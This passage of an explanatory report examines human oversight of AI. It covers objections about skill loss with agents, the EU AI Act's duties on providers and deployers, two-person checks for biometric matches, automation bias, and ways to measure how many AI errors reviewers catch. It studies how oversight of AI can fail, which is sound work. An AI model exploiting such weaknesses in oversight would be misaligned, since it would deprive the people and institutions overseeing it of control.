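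Mitchell and colleagues respond to several objections. One is that people may adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. Another is that better tools will solve the problem. They agree that tools help, but say users still need critical thinking to evaluate explanations, and heavy use may weaken it. They also reject the claim that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, because nobody has yet shown that it will, and training on the approvals of inattentive people could make matters worse.

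A further objection is that some of the lost skills may matter less now. In Anthropic's data, people outside software occupations achieved verifiable success in 29% of the sessions that produced code, compared with 34% for people in software. Understanding the problem may matter more than practice in writing code. But these success rates measure whether people finished their tasks, and spotting a security flaw may still require the lost skills.

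Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies that include regular work without AI, rotation between tasks, and planted errors that reveal when someone has stopped checking. They also want organisations to keep oversight separate from people who benefit when the AI's output is approved. An employer could test the first remedy by choosing some teams at random to do part of their work without AI for a year. If the argument is right, these teams should keep more of their unaided skill than the other teams and catch more errors planted in an agent's work.

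## The EU AI Act: what the law requires of the people who oversee AI

Employers can, for now, decide whether to test how well their reviewers catch errors. In the European Union, the AI Act will restrict employers' choices about how to oversee the high-risk systems they use. A system can be high-risk because it belongs to a product that already needs a safety check, such as a medical device, or because of its use, for example in hiring, lending or education. An ordinary coding agent usually fits neither category, so the Act's oversight rules do not cover its permission prompts.

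The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. A hospital that buys software for reading scans is a deployer, and the company that makes the software is the provider.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 applies to providers. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They can build the oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, reviewers must be able to:

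- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system
- stop it safely

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The Act doesn't specify how much competence is necessary or how to measure it. A large company that breaches these duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

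### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 has an extra rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on camera with a database of photographs. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Some of the most likely uses are in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where the rule does not apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

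A second check adds less protection when both people find the same errors hard, as the arithmetic of paired reviewers showed. That is likely here because both reviewers would normally compare the same two photographs, and software that searches a large database for the closest face will tend to confuse people who look alike. The Act's introductory recitals suggest that it can be enough for the system's log to record the two checks. A log can show that two people clicked "confirm", but not whether the first person's verdict influenced the second. Hiding that verdict and the software's match score would make the checks more independent, although both reviewers would still find lookalikes hard to tell apart.

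The rule also protects only against false matches. Requiring two confirmations makes it more likely that reviewers reject a true match, and neither reviewer sees the people the software failed to match.

### When the rules apply

None of these duties applied yet in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording.

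| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed by use, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a product under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Even after these dates, the duties will not cover a type of system already on the market unless its design changes significantly. A company could therefore buy a hiring tool in 2029 that is exempt because the same version first went on sale in early 2027. Existing systems intended for public authorities are exempt only until a later deadline.

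The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit Article 14 for products whose own safety law gives equal or better protection, which could include medical devices. This power does not extend to Article 26. A hospital could therefore keep its full duty to choose competent reviewers even if the Commission reduces the software maker's duty.

The detailed guidance is still incomplete. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, a technical standard the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and by October 2026 had finished only one harmonised standard, on quality management.

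The standard on human oversight is still a draft. DIN, Germany's standards body, published it in August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October. The draft has clauses on testing for automation bias and, for remote biometric identification, on the independence and competence of reviewers. The part on automation bias is no more than a page long.

The amended Act also calls for Commission guidelines on both articles but sets no deadline. Spain's AI supervisory agency has a guideline on human oversight (AESIA, 2025), which it last revised in December 2025 and planned to update once the Omnibus passed.

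### Why the law names only one bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 is probably the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found little in the drafting history to explain why it names automation bias but no other. The Commission's first draft of April 2021 already mentioned automation bias. An opinion from the European Parliament warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgement and cited experiments showing the effects, but the final recitals leave this out.

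Laux and Ruschemeier interpret the choice as a preference for human autonomy, in which wrongly rejecting an AI's advice is less serious than wrongly following it. The Act does not mention algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. Providers may therefore have an incentive to design systems that encourage people to reject the AI's advice too often. The resulting mistakes would harm deployers and the people the decisions concern.

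The bail judges' overrides and the breast screening readers' rejections of correct recalls show that this is a real problem. Neither is automation bias, the one bias the law names, so a provider who concentrates on that bias would miss both. The general requirement of effective oversight could still cover them.

### Who is responsible, and how anyone could prove a failure

The Act mentions automation bias only in the article on providers' duties, although providers control few of its causes. The causes that Laux and Ruschemeier list include tiredness, personality, workload, training, accountability and screen design. The provider controls the screen design and the instructions, while the deployer controls the workload and most of the training. The only way to control personality is to choose different reviewers.

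Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 should be read together with Article 14, so that deployers must also make reviewers aware of automation bias to the extent that deployers control its causes. This reading seems sensible, but it is not stated in the Act, and courts cannot settle the point until the duties apply.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning in the manual is not enough to meet a provider's duty, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They want measures that make automation bias less likely. The trial in Pakistan supports them, since wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI.

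Suppose a bank's reviewer approves a wrongful refusal of credit, and a regulator suspects automation bias. One decision proves little, since she might have made the same mistake without the AI. Re-running the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is the only practical evidence for now. An expert could examine what the bank told its reviewers, or check time stamps for cases approved too fast to have been read, though a quick approval may also mean that the case was easy.

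Proof is harder still when there is no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider considers it fair if it selects women at a rate at least 80% of the rate for men. If the tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, which fails the test. A reviewer may reasonably think the process was fair anyway, and EU discrimination law does not bind her to the provider's figure. The sample is also far too small to settle the matter, since she would need roughly 350 applicants of each sex to reliably detect a true difference between 30% and 40%. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* likewise concludes that effective oversight is hard to assess with traditional compliance testing.

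The Commission estimated that 5–15% of AI systems would be high-risk. However, a provider can exempt a system from these duties, even if its use is listed as high-risk, by judging for itself that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only supports a human assessment. Laux and Ruschemeier object that, because of automation bias, such support can in effect become the decision.

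### Flawed assumptions about oversight

In its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, lists twelve flawed assumptions that organisations make about oversight. Two are about the technology, including that a system will hand unusual cases to a person. Seven are about how people and systems interact, including that automation does not influence human judgement, that people and machines work better together, and that explanations improve oversight. The last three are that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it, and have the right intentions.

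Most of these assumptions are sometimes true, but it is a mistake to rely on them without checking. Explanations, for example, helped in some of the experiments described earlier but not in others. The EDPS defines effective oversight as involvement that has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, though it does not offer a legal interpretation of the Act. By that definition, the average bail judge's oversight was ineffective, however well qualified the judge was.

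One of the twelve assumptions is that oversight can make up for a system's shortcomings. The Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this for discrimination in an experiment with about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from either a generic AI that discriminated or an AI programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either AI, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias, though the professionals' own biases still affected them. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that reviewers need guidance on when to override the AI.

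Overrides may not remove discrimination. Suppose reviewers repeatedly choose between an equally qualified man and woman, and the AI recommends the woman only 40% of the time. If they override 20% of its recommendations, regardless of whom it favours, they choose the woman in 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60%, or 44%, of cases, so most of the gap remains. To close it, they would have to override recommendations for men more often than those for women, but each recommendation can look reasonable on its own. This discrimination is visible only across many decisions, so someone who audits the totals can find it more easily than a reviewer who sees one pair at a time.

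### Design of the system or performance of the reviewer

Article 14 mainly regulates the system's design, and Article 26 the reviewer's qualifications and working conditions. Neither sets a minimum share of the AI's errors that reviewers must catch, although Article 15 requires providers to state the AI's own accuracy in the instructions. Two banks could use the same lending tool and give their reviewers the same training, yet reviewers at one could catch 80% of the tool's errors and those at the other 40%. Both banks would appear to comply unless somebody measured how many errors their reviewers caught.

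The word "effectively" in Article 14 allows a stricter reading, and Laux and Ruschemeier take it as the legal standard. EU data protection law already comes closer to a test of behaviour. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can count as an automated decision if the lender's final decision depends decisively on it, even if a person formally makes that final decision. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a bank could therefore satisfy the AI Act's oversight articles and still be making automated decisions under data protection law.

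Legislators have relaxed the requirement for general knowledge of AI. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since the Omnibus, they only have to support its development and need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. Article 26 still requires reviewers of high-risk systems to have the necessary competence.

There is a good case for regulating design first, because a regulator can inspect a design before anyone is harmed, and a better screen or a fairer AI helps weak reviewers as well as strong ones. But a design that works for the average reviewer leaves the differences between reviewers in place, and the Act gives deployers little reason to measure them.

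### Four ways to regulate performance

The law could require reviewers to pass a qualification test, as drivers must. This is the simplest option, and employers could use it to exclude people who catch almost no errors. But short tests, such as one that requires reviewers to catch at least 16 of 20 planted errors, often misclassify people.

| Reviewer's true catch rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
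| 60% | 5% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 96% |

More than a third of reviewers who really catch 80% of errors would fail the test, and a reviewer who catches 70% has a 56% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. A longer test would be more accurate but would take more time away from work. A certificate also shows how someone performed while rested and expecting errors, and they may perform worse by the end of a long shift.

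Measuring catch rates with probe questions that plant errors in normal work would include the effects of tiredness and workload. But at one planted error per working day, 100 would take about five months, and a reviewer who caught 70 of them could still have a true catch rate from 60% to 78%. She would also work under permanent surveillance, and her employer could use the record to dismiss her. The Act classes AI that evaluates workers' performance, or assigns them tasks based on their behaviour or traits, as high-risk. A plain tally of planted errors may fall outside that category. Deferral software that learns which employee to trust probably falls inside it, and would then also need human oversight.

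A regulator could reduce the surveillance by asking only for a team's results. Together, twenty reviewers would see 2,000 planted errors in the same five months, enough to measure their average catch rate to within about 2 percentage points. But an average wouldn't show whether some reviewers were weak, so the employer could also report the spread of catch rates without names. That would work for a large team but hardly for a team of four, where everyone could guess which rate belonged to whom.

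Rotation requires no individual records. Reviewers would alternate between checking AI output and other work, and change partners where two people check each case. This should limit fatigue and prevent two weak reviewers from always working together. But if each person reviews for only half a shift, the employer needs twice as many trained reviewers, and each gets half the practice. Rotation could also bring in people who know the subject less well, and the annotation experiment showed how often people miss errors when they don't know the rules. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating tasks, but none of the experiments described so far measured whether rotation raises the catch rate.

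The most demanding option is to require proof that oversight works before a system goes into use. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing a particular oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but expect little support for such a costly rule. Among the physicians who judged heart sounds, true catch rates seemed to vary with a standard deviation of about 20 points. If other reviewers vary as much, a provider would need about 80 of them, each given 20 planted errors, to measure the average catch rate to within 5 points. If each reviewer saw those errors among 100 cases and spent three minutes on each case, the test would take roughly 400 hours of skilled work. A large maker of medical software could afford that, but a small company might not be able to, and a major update would require a new test.

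Proof from the provider would also be weak evidence about a small deployer's reviewers. With the same spread, a hospital with five reviewers could easily have an average catch rate 17 points above or below the provider's figure, so it would still have to test its own staff. The provider's test is more useful for finding out whether oversight works at all, by comparing reviewers who use the AI with the AI alone. If the reviewers make the results worse, neither the provider nor the deployer should count them as a safeguard.
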